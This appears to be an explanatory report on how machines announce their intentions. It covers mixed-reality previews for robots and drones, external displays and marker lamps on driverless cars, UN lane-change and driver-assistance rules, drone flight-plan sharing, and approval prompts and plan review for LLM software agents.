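*Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the wearer sets a goal for the gripper with hand gestures, inspects the planned path, and says "move" to approve it or asks for a different one. This turns the preview into a request for prior approval, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

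Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, tested headset graphics with a drone. In a talk of the same title, Wei (2019) describes how 60 people in five groups threaded beads for eight minutes at workstations they shared with the drone. Whenever it came to their station, they had to move at least 2 metres away and wait. One group saw no graphics. The others saw lines to the drone's next stop with arrival times, an arrow along its path, a large eye that showed which way it was facing, or a radar-like map of its position. The lines, the arrow and the eye made people significantly more efficient, and the lines made the drone's plans clearest. Wei reports no such gain for the radar, which didn't show where the drone was going.

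Headsets help only the people who wear them. They may suit trained factory workers, but passers-by won't have them, and Walker's participants found theirs uncomfortable. Phones are more common, and NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* reports that people anticipated a robot's behaviour better when a phone showed its goal, route and safety zones over the real scene. But a pedestrian has to notice the robot before pointing a phone at it.

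### What a driverless car can display

Bystanders may not have any equipment to receive a signal from a driverless car, so most designs put the signal on the car. An external display, often called an eHMI (external human-machine interface), is a lamp, screen, projection or sound on the outside of a vehicle. Designers have tried text on windscreens, strips of light on bumpers, and crossings projected onto the road.

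A car's display can describe the car's own plan, as in "I am stopping", or instruct the pedestrian, as in "You may cross". The car controls its own plan, but the instruction also implies that crossing is safe, which depends on the other lane, cyclists and everyone else nearby. A car could stop as signaled for a pedestrian who then steps in front of a second car coming the other way. An instruction may suit newcomers in a hallway, where the robot is the only hazard, but it is riskier on a road.

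Strips of light don't give people instructions and don't need translation. A common design pulses slowly in cyan, a greenish blue, to show that the car is giving way. Some people would prefer amber or red because they are easier to see, but those colours already have meanings in traffic. Cyan has no established meaning, which avoids that conflict but means people have to learn what it stands for.

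The display also has to come on at a useful moment. It can light up at a fixed distance from the pedestrian, when the car starts to brake, or only when the car has stopped. It can also show a message only if the car and the pedestrian seem likely to mispredict each other's actions.

### A display that responds to the pedestrian

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, built a display of this last kind. Their program uses speeds and distances to estimate whether the car and the pedestrian will each go first or give way. They trained it on drone footage of 275 encounters at junctions without traffic lights, and it classified about 95% of the moments correctly.

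The program expresses its estimates as two scores between 0 and 1, *v* for the vehicle and *p* for the pedestrian. A score near 1 means that the party looks set to go first, and a score near 0 means that it looks set to give way. The program then combines them:

Cooperation score = v(1 − p) + p(1 − v)

If *v* is 0.05 and *p* is 0.95, the car is giving way to a pedestrian who is ready to go. The cooperation score is about 0.905, so no message is necessary. If *v* and *p* are both 0.9, both parties are about to go, and the cooperation score is 0.18. The score is also 0.18 if *v* and *p* are both 0.1, because each party is waiting for the other. The display lights up when the two parties' intentions clash in one of these ways and the cooperation score is below 0.9.

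Thirty-two people tested the system by crossing a two-lane road in virtual reality. A driverless car approached in one lane and a human-driven car in the other, both at 7 metres per second (about 25 km/h). In one scene the driverless car stopped for the pedestrian and its display could show "WALK", while in the other it drove on and the display could show "DON'T WALK". Everyone experienced both scenes with no display, with a display that lit up at 25 metres, and with one that responded to conflict. The table gives the average results.

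| Scene and measure | No display | Lit at 25 metres | Lit on conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stops: first look to steady crossing | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Car stops: hesitation | 5.6 s | 4.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Car stops: attention to other traffic (0–10, self-rated) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Car drives on: first look to starting to stop | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Car drives on: attention to other traffic (0–10, self-rated) | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

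Both displays helped people cross sooner in front of the stopping car, but the fixed one also seems to have distracted them from the rest of the road, including the human-driven car. Sun and colleagues measured the time gap between when the pedestrian and the human-driven car would reach the point where their paths crossed. When the driverless car drove on without a display, about half of the gaps were between 2 and 5 seconds. With the fixed display, the middle half were between 1.4 and 3.8 seconds, and with the responsive one, between 1.7 and 4.5 seconds.

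In the stopping scene, the responsive display lit up in every trial and showed the same word as the fixed one, so any advantage had to come from its timing. The researchers describe one participant who had not yet looked at the car when the fixed display came on, and who paused and watched the car for 3.75 seconds before crossing. The same person set off within about a second when the responsive display came on.

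When the driverless car drove on, the responsive display lit up in only 17 of 32 trials. Fewer messages mean less distraction, but a pedestrian who sees a dark display cannot tell whether the program has found no conflict or the car has not detected them.

### One light band for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Drivers and cyclists, as well as pedestrians, have to guess what a driverless car will do. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people meet driverless cars in virtual reality as a pedestrian, as the driver of an ordinary car and as a cyclist. The driverless cars always gave way. In half of the scenes, the cars had a cyan light band on all four sides that pulsed to show they were giving way. The surroundings were empty, had people standing nearby, or had someone crossing the participant's path. Each participant went through all 18 combinations of role, light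 band and surroundings.

The pedestrian had to cross a two-lane road, and the cyclist had to ride straight on past driverless cars turning right. The driver had to turn left at a crossroads without signs or lights, where three cars had arrived together. Under German priority rules, each car had to wait for another, so none could go until one gave way.

The light band improved people's ratings in all three roles. Mental demand fell from 10.2 to 7.8 on a 20-point scale, and trust rose from 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5. Perceived safety rose from 0.6 to 1.6 on a scale from −3 to +3.

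The effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent. Drivers entered the crossroads about 1.3 seconds sooner when the driverless car had the light band, but cyclists entered the junction 1.4 seconds later. Pedestrians showed no significant change. In two of the three settings, cyclists also spent more of their time looking at driverless cars with the band, so reading the signal may have slowed them down.

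In *From Passersby to Placemaking*, Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026) showed 25 people three decorative displays in virtual reality, including one that projected glowing waves onto the ground around the car. The more attractive people found the displays, the safer they felt. A pleasant light could therefore make people feel safer without helping them judge whether the car would stop.

Colley and colleagues wanted to know how intuitive the light strip was and say they did not explain its meaning. However, the introductory text for those scenes told participants that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. The study therefore shows that people liked a signal that had already been explained to them, which is weaker evidence that someone who had not been told its meaning would understand it. Most participants were students, and all were between 21 and 30 years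 old.

### Displays or clear braking

Supporters of external displays can point to faster crossings in Sun and colleagues' experiment and better ratings in both. Sceptics reply that people mostly judge a car by its speed and braking. If so, people already get most of the information they need from a car that slows down early and clearly.

Colley and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' case. They cite earlier research showing that road users rely mainly on a vehicle's movement and usually read it correctly when it is unambiguous, and they say people rarely need an explicit signal. They think displays help when a car begins to slow, because it might be stopping, slowing as a precaution or responding to uncertainty about what to do. They expected the signal to matter most when a car gives way, so they tested only cars that did.

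Sun and colleagues' results fit this view. When the driverless car drove on at a steady speed, their program found no conflict in almost half the trials. They conclude that people could generally tell from the car's movement that it would not stop.

Neither experiment compared a display with earlier braking. In Sun and colleagues' stopping scene, the fixed sign came on when the car was 25 metres from the pedestrian. The car began to brake about 1.4 seconds later, at 15 metres, and stopped 2.5 metres away. If it had braked evenly from 25 metres, it would have given the same notice without a sign and stopped only about 1.4 seconds later. But it would have braked at roughly 1.1 metres per second squared instead of 2.0, and people might not notice such a gentle slowdown. An experiment comparing early braking with an early sign would test the sceptics' claim directly.

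A late display adds little to what the braking has already shown. Some of Colley and colleagues' participants complained that the light band came on at the last second, and one thought the cars showed their intentions later with the band than without it. The researchers recommend signalling 3 to 5 seconds before the car would reach the person. Sun and colleagues' fixed sign was within that range, at about 3.6 seconds, but it was also the one that drew attention away from other traffic.

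Braking is also harder to fake than a lit sign. Designers should therefore get the braking right first and add a display mainly for slow, ambiguous encounters such as the three-car standoff. The sign should come on before the car stops and show the car's planned action rather than an instruction to walk. Even a truthful sign may make traffic worse if pedestrians learn to exploit cars that reliably stop.

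### Several people watching one car

Most experiments with external displays involve one pedestrian and one car. Colley and colleagues' virtual streets were busier, but the other people were simulated, and only the participant had to act on the light band. The results suggest that pedestrians, drivers and cyclists can each use the same signal. A shared signal is convenient because many people switch between these roles in a single day, and a separate display for each role would be confusing. But the study doesn't show what happens when several people act on one signal at the same time.

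A light band that looks the same from every side can show that a driverless car is stopping, but not for whom. If the car pulses its band because it is stopping for a pedestrian, an oncoming driver waiting to turn across its path sees the same pulse and may take it as an invitation to go. The band also can't confirm that the car has recognised a particular person and is waiting for their reaction, as one of Colley and colleagues' participants wanted.

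An instruction such as "WALK" makes the problem worse, because it can be right for an adult at the kerb and wrong for a child further along the road. Sun and colleagues' program compares the car's intention with one pedestrian's, so it would need a way to handle several people. If the car's intention conflicts with one person's and agrees with another's, both people still see the sign. A projection on the ground or a message to one person's phone could be more selective, but these bring back the difficulties with lighting and equipment.

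### Turquoise lamps that show who is driving

The external signal closest to wide adoption is a turquoise marker lamp, a status signal that shows that a car is driving itself but not what it will do next. SAE International, an engineering standards body, describes such lamps in a recommended practice called J3134. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, a UN body, recommends that highly automated vehicles communicate their intention as well as their status.

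The lamps help police in nearby vehicles tell whether a car is driving itself. On the car industry's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5, a level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions but needs someone ready to take over. That person may be allowed to watch a film while the system is on, although doing so at the wheel of an ordinary car would be an offence.

Mercedes-Benz has tested blue-green marker lamps on cars with Drive Pilot, its level 3 system. Nevada and California allowed the lamps at the end of 2023. Under California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024), the company must own the test cars and keep one of its employees in the driver's seat. The lamps must follow J3134 and, except in stationary tests and demonstrations, may light up only while Drive Pilot is engaged. Mercedes-Benz's *Automated driving in Germany* (2025) announced a similar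 exemption for test vehicles in Germany until July 2028.

*ADS Marker Lamps*, a paper on Mercedes-Benz's own trials in the United States and Germany, reports that the lamps did not impede traffic or create unnecessary risk for other road users, and that customers responded well to them. This is some evidence that the lamps do no harm, but it does not show that they help other road users.

Pedestrians could also confuse turquoise marker lamps with cyan light bands, which look much alike. A steady turquoise lamp means "this car is driving itself", while a pulsing cyan band means "this car is giving way". A pedestrian who has learned what the cyan band means might see a marker lamp on an approaching car and step into the road. Colley and colleagues put both kinds of signal on their simulated cars, but those cars always gave way, so the experiment could not reveal this mistake.

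International rules are still in draft. In March 2026, a UN task force discussed whether rear lamps should be compulsory and whether the lamps comply with the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. According to the session's report, UNECE's *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026), several technical issues remained unresolved. *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft regulation dated 7 September from GTB, an association of vehicle lighting experts, covers front, rear and side lamps. It specifies a blue-green colour and separate brightness levels for day and night, and would require the lamps to switch on automatically whenever the automated system is driving.

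The draft sets requirements for the lamps "if fitted", so it would not oblige manufacturers to install them. A tentative provision would also leave countries free to ban their use, so a lamp that meets the standard could be legal in one country and banned in the next. The drafters still have to decide which vehicles the rule covers, how to define day and night, whether to allow lamps on the roof, and whether a marker lamp can share a unit with a direction indicator. California's permit already forbids combining the marker lamps optically with any other required or permitted light.

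Turquoise may lose its meaning as a sign of automated driving before the rules are ready. Bryant Walker Smith's *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* describes cars in a Chinese shopping mall with turquoise lights around their headlights, bumpers and mirrors. The cars came from more than one manufacturer and had only level 2 systems, which help with steering and speed but leave a human driver responsible. At least one Chinese robotaxi operator uses similar colours on cars that do drive themselves.

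A marker lamp reliably identifies self-driving cars only if other cars don't have it. If 1,000 self-driving cars and 9,000 ordinary ones showed turquoise lights on the same roads, an officer who assumed that a car with the lights was driving itself would be right only 10% of the time. Smith had seen these lights mostly in showrooms rather than on public roads, so regulators may still have time to act. He urges them to watch for turquoise lights on new, imported and retrofitted vehicles.

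## Advance notice in road and air traffic

Every car already has direction indicators to signal a manoeuvre. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to give clear and sufficient warning before they move sideways, and to keep the indicator on until they have finished. It doesn't specify how many seconds are sufficient. Human drivers can judge that for themselves, but a programmer needs numbers, and UN vehicle regulations supply some of them.

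### An automated lane change, step by step

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It divides a lane change into six steps:

1. The car turns on its indicator.
2. It suspends the function that keeps it in its lane.
3. It moves sideways toward the lane marking.
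4. It crosses the marking. The crossing starts when the outer edge of the front tyre passes the outer edge of the marking, and ends when the rear wheels are fully across.
5. It resumes lane keeping.
6. It turns off the indicator.

The car turns on its indicator before it moves sideways, and its drift toward the lane marking then confirms the signal, much as a robot arm's early swing shows which cup it is reaching for. The car should drift and cross the marking in one continuous movement and keep the added sideways acceleration to about 1 m/s². If it crosses several lanes in a row, the indicator may stay on, but following drivers must be able to see each lane change as a separate movement.

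Before starting a lane change, an autonomous car needs working sensors to the front, side and rear, and a gap in the next lane that is already there or about to open. An ordinary lane change also needs a reason, such as a slower vehicle ahead. The car may still abandon the change partway and steer back if traffic allows, so the indicator signals an intention but doesn't guarantee that the car will complete the change.

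Regulation 157 sets no general minimum for how long the indicator must be on before the vehicle crosses into the next lane, leaving that to each country's traffic rules. The exact times it does set concern the driver approaching from behind.

### What three seconds of indicating is worth

A car that changes lanes in front of a faster one forces it to brake. Regulation 157 limits how hard that braking may be, and it specifies how soon after the crossing starts the driver behind may be expected to begin. If the car changing lanes holds its speed, the gap it needs at the start of the crossing is:

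Gap = Δv × B + Δv² / (2A) + v × C

Here v is the speed of the car changing lanes and Δv is how much faster the other car is going. B is the delay before the other driver brakes, A is the other car's deceleration, and C is the time gap that must remain, usually 1 second. The first term is the distance the other car gains before it brakes, and the second is the distance it gains while braking.

For an ordinary lane change, A is 3.0 m/s² and B is normally 1.4 seconds. B falls to 0.4 seconds if the car's sensors detected the whole width of the approaching vehicle for at least 1 second of the sideways drift, presumably because a driver whose car is in full view could also see the drift and has used that second to react.

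The rules are looser for a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop because the driver has not responded to a request to take over or because of a serious failure. The deceleration expected of the vehicle approaching from behind rises to 3.7 m/s². Its driver may also be expected to brake at the moment the car's tyre crosses the line, provided that the indicator has been on for at least 3.0 seconds before the crossing, the car has drifted visibly for at least 1 second, and the approaching vehicle is in full view.

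Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and another is approaching at 35 (126 km/h):

| Type of lane change | Notice before the crossing | Delay (B) | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Less than 1 s of visible drift | 1.4 s | 56 m |
| Ordinary | At least 1 s of visible drift | 0.4 s | 46 m |
| Minimum risk | Less than 1 s of visible drift | 1.4 s | 53 m |
| Minimum risk | At least 1 s of visible drift | 0.4 s | 43 m |
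| Minimum risk | The same, plus at least 3 s of indicator | 0 s | 39 m |

Full notice therefore lets a stopping car move into a gap 14 metres shorter than it would need if the notice didn't count. The gap can be shorter still if the car is moving toward a slower lane or the hard shoulder, because C is then only half a second. The zero delay never applies to an ordinary lane change, however long the car indicates. That difference seems sensible, because a car that can't reach the hard shoulder may have to stop in a lane of moving traffic.

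The shorter gap depends on the other driver noticing the indicator. If that driver ignores it and brakes at 3.7 m/s² only 1.4 seconds after the crossing begins, the cars come within about 11 metres of each other instead of 25. This avoids a collision but leaves no room for a second mistake.

A stopping car also has to choose between two signals, because its hazard lights and indicators use the same lamps. It turns on its hazard lights when the stopping manoeuvre begins, so to change lanes it must switch to the indicator and then back to the hazard lights afterwards. It must also normally wait 3 seconds after the manoeuvre begins before starting a lane change.

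These timing rules do not apply when a crash is imminent. If the car swerves to avoid a collision, it has to indicate only if it will cross into another lane by more than 30 centimetres. It must then indicate as it starts to cross, unless national rules say otherwise. This is close to level 6.5 on the extended scale of automation, where the machine gives notice as it acts.

When the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the car has to assume that one is approaching just beyond their range, at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. If the car is doing 100 km/h and the other vehicle 160, the formula gives a gap of about 81 metres, so the rear sensors have to reach at least that far. On a German autobahn with no speed limit, a vehicle might approach at 220 km/h, which would require a gap of about 226 metres.

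A later amendment allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the car can judge how fast another vehicle is approaching and cope with that speed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. All 37 of the countries and other parties present voted for the amendment.

### Asking the driver first

The driver inside a car may be able to prevent a lane change that the driver behind can only react to. In cars that only assist the driver, UN rules at first let the driver decide whether to change lanes.

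Under Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, the driver orders a lane change by switching on the indicator, and the car may not cross the line for at least 3 seconds. The regulation also defines a category of system that suggests a lane change and carries it out only if the driver confirms. This arrangement is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Regulation 171 covers a wider range of driver assistance. The original text, *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), distinguishes between manoeuvres the driver initiates, those the driver confirms and those the system initiates. When the driver initiates a manoeuvre, the system only assists and need not ensure that it is legal, but a system that initiates manoeuvres must be designed to follow national traffic rules. The driver remains responsible in either case, and the driver's involvement is meant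 to compensate for rules that the system gets wrong.

An amendment known as the 02 series extends what the system may do by itself. The UN working party on automated vehicles backed it in January 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records its adoption that June. A car may overtake, for example, without explicit confirmation. The driver's hands may be off the wheel on motorways but must stay on it on other roads, and a monitoring system checks that the driver is looking ahead. (Makers of coding agents have moved away from confirmation in a similar way.)

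The main argument for the change is that it reduces the driver's workload, which assistance is meant to reduce under Regulation 171. A driver who has to answer a prompt before every overtaking manoeuvre may look at the dashboard when they most need to check the mirrors. A driver watching the road with both hands on the wheel can also stop an unwanted lane change quickly. The amendment also tightens the rules on driver monitoring, which should make it harder for drivers to stop watching the road.

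The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, objects that drivers pay less attention as assistance improves. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it argues that looking toward the road doesn't show that a driver is ready to act, because eye tracking can't detect whether the driver's mind is elsewhere. Yet the driver remains fully responsible in law. ETSC also points out that no central EU agency monitors crashes involving these systems, whereas manufacturers in the United States must report such crashes to a federal regulator.

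The introduction to Regulation 171 supports much of this. It acknowledges that better systems lead drivers to supervise less, and that monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is wandering.

Some governments also had doubts. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked at the January session whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety faults, which left the question open. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but feared that the systems were coming too close to full automation.

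The difference is the same as between levels 5 and 6 of the scale. If the driver does nothing, a car that needs confirmation stays in its lane, which is usually safe, while one that doesn't need it changes lanes. ETSC's objection is therefore strongest for hands-off driving on motorways, where a driver who disagrees has to notice the manoeuvre, take hold of the wheel and steer against it before the car crosses the line. Crash data could show how often drivers fail to do this, so the lack of a European agency to collect them is a serious gap.

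### What fully automated vehicles must tell other road users

Once a vehicle can drive without human supervision, the only people on the road who receive its signals may be those outside it. Two UN bodies deal with this. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) oversees the treaties on traffic rules, and a separate forum, WP.29, writes the technical regulations for vehicles.

In a resolution adopted in 2018, WP.1 recommended that automated vehicles communicate their status and intention clearly and consistently to their users and to other road users. The resolution is not binding, and it doesn't specify which signals a vehicle should use or how early it should give them.

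WP.29's new Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, will bind manufacturers who seek approval under it. It is not yet in force, although WP.29 approved it in June 2026 and UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected it to take effect in about a month. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

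Regulation 185 makes the automated system responsible for steering, braking, signalling and obeying traffic rules, so the vehicle has to use its indicators as a human driver would. The regulation doesn't require an external display to announce that the vehicle will yield. The group that drafted it lists external displays among the subjects that the first version does not address (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

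That omission follows earlier advice from the UN's lighting specialists. They recommended requiring no lamps beyond those on ordinary cars, but wanted common standards for the marker lamps described earlier. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they thought means other than lamps might also meet safety needs.

This approach doesn't require road users to learn new signals, and it fits the evidence that people rely mainly on a car's movement. However, an ordinary car has no lamp that means "I am letting you go first". Human drivers can show this with a wave or a nod, but a driverless car can show it only by braking.

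Regulators may yet allow more kinds of signals. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would add rules for indicators that project chevrons onto the road. The drafting group planned to discuss interactions with other road users at a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

### Cars that broadcast their plans

Automated vehicles also have to read these signals. Before an ordinary lane change, Regulation 157 requires a car to determine whether another vehicle is moving into the same space, partly from that vehicle's indicator. If the car's sensors can't detect indicators in some area, it generally has to delay the lane change while another vehicle is there. A radio message would avoid this problem because it can travel around a lorry and carry far more detail than a flashing lamp.

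SAE International's standard J3216 sorts such messages into four classes of cooperation:

| Class | What the vehicle communicates | Example when joining a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| A: status sharing | Where it is and what it senses | "I am on the slip road at 25 metres per second." |
| B: intent sharing | What it plans to do | "I will enter the right-hand lane in 6 seconds." |
| C: agreement seeking | A joint plan, which others can accept or refuse | "Will you leave me a gap?" |
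| D: prescriptive | An instruction that the receiver follows | "Move out of the right-hand lane." |

In American trials, cars send a basic safety message about ten times a second with their position, speed and heading. This message is a status signal, which puts it in class A. Class B is an announcement in the full sense. Class C resembles prior approval, except that another vehicle gives the approval. Class D is for senders with authority over traffic, such as a road operator clearing a lane after a crash.

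Earlier notice allows gentler braking. If an automated car is going 10 metres per second faster than a car about to join its lane, and receives notice 6 seconds before the lane change, it can match speeds by slowing at about 1.7 m/s². If it starts braking 3 seconds before the lane change, it has to slow at 3.3 m/s², which is more than Regulation 157 allows an ordinary lane change to impose.

J3216 only defines terms and doesn't require any vehicle to transmit. A broadcast plan also reaches only vehicles with a compatible radio, so a car that broadcasts a planned lane change still needs its indicator as long as older cars share the road.

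### Drones that file their flights before take-off

Small drones can be hard to see from one another, and many fly beyond the sight of their pilots, so lamps would be of little use. An operator can instead announce a whole flight before take-off by filing the blocks of airspace the drone will occupy, each with a start and an end time. ASTM International's standard F3548, published in 2021, calls such a plan an operational intent and describes how competing companies' software can exchange and compare these plans.

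The operator sends the plan to a service supplier, which checks a shared directory to see which other suppliers have flights nearby. The directory doesn't hold the full plans, so the supplier requests them from those other suppliers. It then looks for blocks that overlap in area, height and time. Overlap in only two of the three is harmless, because one drone passes above the other, beside it or after it has gone.

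Suppose a delivery drone's operator has filed a plan to use a block of airspace over a park, between 60 and 90 metres up, from 10:00 to 10:04. A second operator wants to send a survey drone across the same park between 50 and 80 metres up, from 10:03 to 10:06. The blocks overlap between 60 and 80 metres from 10:03 to 10:04. If the two flights have equal priority and the local rules forbid overlaps, the second operator has to change its plan. The survey drone can enter the park after 10:04, stay below 60 metres or fly around the park.

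Two operators might also file conflicting plans if each checks before the other's plan appears. F3548 prevents this by giving every version of a plan its own code. To register a flight, a supplier has to give the directory the current codes for all the plans nearby. If another plan has appeared or changed since the supplier checked, the supplier doesn't have its current code, so the directory rejects the request and the supplier has to check again.

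An urgent flight can displace one filed earlier. If an ambulance drone with higher priority needs the airspace over the park at 10:02, its supplier can file a plan that overlaps the delivery drone's block. The delivery company's supplier then receives a notification, and the delivery drone has to make way.

EU Regulation 2021/664 requires a check of this kind in airspace that a country designates as "U-space". Operators need an authorisation for each flight and must activate it before take-off. Certain special operations, such as police and medical flights, have priority. Otherwise, the operator that files first keeps the space. The EU's aviation safety agency recognises F3548 as a way to meet the requirement.

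In the United States, the FAA let the drone delivery companies Wing and Zipline begin sharing airspace near Dallas in 2024, using software to exchange their flight plans. Part 108, a rule the agency proposed in August 2025, would require operators flying drones beyond the pilot's sight to check their plans against those of other drones in this way.

Filing early uses up airspace. A drone flying at 15 metres per second crosses a 300-metre park in 20 seconds, so a four-minute reservation leaves the block empty for more than 90% of that time. Smaller blocks would let more drones fly, but a gust of wind or a late take-off could then put a drone outside its plan. Its supplier must then warn the suppliers of nearby flights. Drones still need a way to avoid aircraft that never filed a plan with these services, such as a low-flying helicopter.

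## How software agents ask before they act

A software agent usually has to clear its actions with the person who gave it the task, whereas a drone operator files its flight plan with other companies' software. The agent asks through an approval prompt, which stops it until that person allows or refuses one proposed action. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so an email stays unsent unless the person approves it.

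Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 paused for approval during a task. They take this as evidence that human approval is more reliable than the automated alternatives. But the count only measures how many products use approval, and companies may have chosen it partly because a prompt is easy to build and leaves the decision with the user.

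### One email, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Send the March budget to our accountant." The agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and an ordinary program around it, often called a harness, which carries out what the model requests. A typical sequence has six steps:

1. The model finds the address and the file, then writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Here the tool sends email, and the inputs are the recipient, the subject, the message and the location of the attachment. Nothing has left the computer yet.
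2. The harness compares the call with its rules, which may let it through, block it or require approval.
3. If the call needs approval, the harness saves it and pauses the agent.
4. The harness shows the user a prompt, ideally with the recipient's full address, the message and an attachment that the user can open.
5. The user answers. If they refuse, the harness reports this to the model, which can propose something else or give up.
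6. If they allow it, the harness runs the saved call and tells the model whether the email went out.

In step 6, the harness must run the saved call rather than ask the model to write it again, because a second version could have a different recipient. Binding is a technical guarantee that the agent carries out exactly the action the user approved. An attachment makes binding harder, because the call may contain only the file's location. If a colleague edits the budget while the prompt is open, the accountant gets a version the user never saw, unless the harness saved a copy of the file with the call.

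Many agents have no email tool and operate a webmail page instead. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes how the model receives a screenshot and returns a batch of actions, such as clicks and typing. The harness carries them out in order and sends back a new screenshot. Writing and sending an email may take dozens of these actions, but only the click on "Send" is hard to undo.

But the harness may receive that click only as a position on the screen, just like a click on "Save draft", so it usually needs a model to recognise what the click will do. The last words of the message and the click that sends it can also arrive in the same batch, so the harness has to check the whole batch before running any of it.

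A dedicated email tool avoids both problems because the call itself shows that it will send a message. OpenAI's page on its coding agent Codex, *Computer Use* (distinct from the similarly titled developer guide), recommends such tools over screen control for repeatable tasks.

### What to approve, when to ask and what to show

Wang and colleagues sort approval prompts by what the user has to approve. Most products in the table are coding agents. The exceptions are Manus, a general-purpose agent, and ChatGPT Actions, which connects ChatGPT to other services.

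| What the user approves | In the email example | Products |
|---|---|---|
| One call or command | Sending this message | Claude Code, Manus, ChatGPT Actions |
| A change to a file | Correcting a total in the budget | Claude Code, Devin |
| A plan | Finding the budget, checking it and sending it | Devin |
| A wider permission | Opening the finance folder | Gemini CLI, Codex |

Agents most commonly ask the user to approve a single call. This is also the most precise kind of request, because the user can see the finished message, but a long task can produce dozens of prompts. Approving a plan takes only one decision, but the user makes it before the message is written. Permission to open the finance folder leaves even more about the email undecided, since it covers every file in the folder and not just the budget.

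The designer also has to decide what triggers a prompt. The simplest rule is to ask every time, as the browser extension Claude in Chrome does in its manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode instead let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, and prompt the user only when the agent needs access to something outside it. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A properly configured sandbox would still stop the email, because sending it means contacting another computer.

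Other products check for dangerous patterns, such as commands on a blocklist. That makes them predictable, but they miss harmful commands that nobody thought to list. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent consult a person when its confidence is low, but this doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes when its confidence is high.

Many approval prompts offer more than "allow" and "refuse". LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user edit the proposed tool call, so someone who spots an old address can correct it before the message is sent. Devin's users can comment on a plan. The most common addition is an answer that the product remembers, such as "always allow".

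An "always allow" permission could cover any email to the accountant or any email to anyone, and a user in the middle of a task may not stop to find out which. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a narrower option, "Allow this action", which covers only one action. On some websites, Claude needs approval for every action.

Wang and colleagues warn that an agent's permissions keep growing as it remembers users' approvals, because few products make it easy to narrow those permissions again. Some products do allow this. OpenAI's Codex, for example, asks before it uses each app on the user's computer, and users can later remove an app from the "Always allow" list. The survey suggests that people rarely do this, so a permission that expires at the end of the task would probably be safer than one the user has to remember to cancel.

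Prompts also differ in how much they show. The barest ones ask whether to allow an action and give almost no detail. Others display the raw command, add an explanation of the risk, or show a file before and after the change. Some start with a summary that the user can expand. Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays accompany file changes and plans, whereas the most common prompt is a single line of raw command. Users therefore get the least help with the question they have to answer most often. (Even a detailed prompt helps only if it describes the action truthfully.)

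### Approving the plan first

In plan review, the user makes a single decision on an agent's whole plan before the agent starts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that can browse the web, run code and work with files. The prototype combines plan review with prompts for individual actions.

Magentic-UI first asks a question if a request is unclear. It then displays a plan as a list of steps in plain language, each assigned to a specialised agent such as the one that runs the browser. The user can edit the steps, ask for a new plan or comment on the current one. Nothing starts until the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept". If the agent later needs a different plan, it must get that one approved too.

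An accepted plan leaves a lot open. On three of the four sets of test tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had only two steps, so one step can cover many clicks. Magentic-UI therefore checks individual actions as well. Its developers label each type of action in advance:

- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling a page. The action goes ahead.
- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve it.
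- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A second language model decides whether to ask the user.

The second model checks whether the action would be hard to undo, affect other people, or put safety or privacy at risk. Under its instructions, clicking a button that sends an email requires approval, as does any action it is unsure about. In the budget example, the user would approve the plan, then the attachment upload, and finally the click on "Send".

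Some of these approval prompts may be unnecessary. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Participants wanted prompts before payments, however, and one also mentioned sending email. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan when they had just asked for the change themselves. The prompts for individual actions accepted only yes or no, and four people wanted a third option.

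Participants preferred the planning step. Several edited the plan to add their own preferences, which the agent had no way to infer. But three complained that the agent did not apply their changes, and a plan the agent doesn't follow gives the user false confidence.

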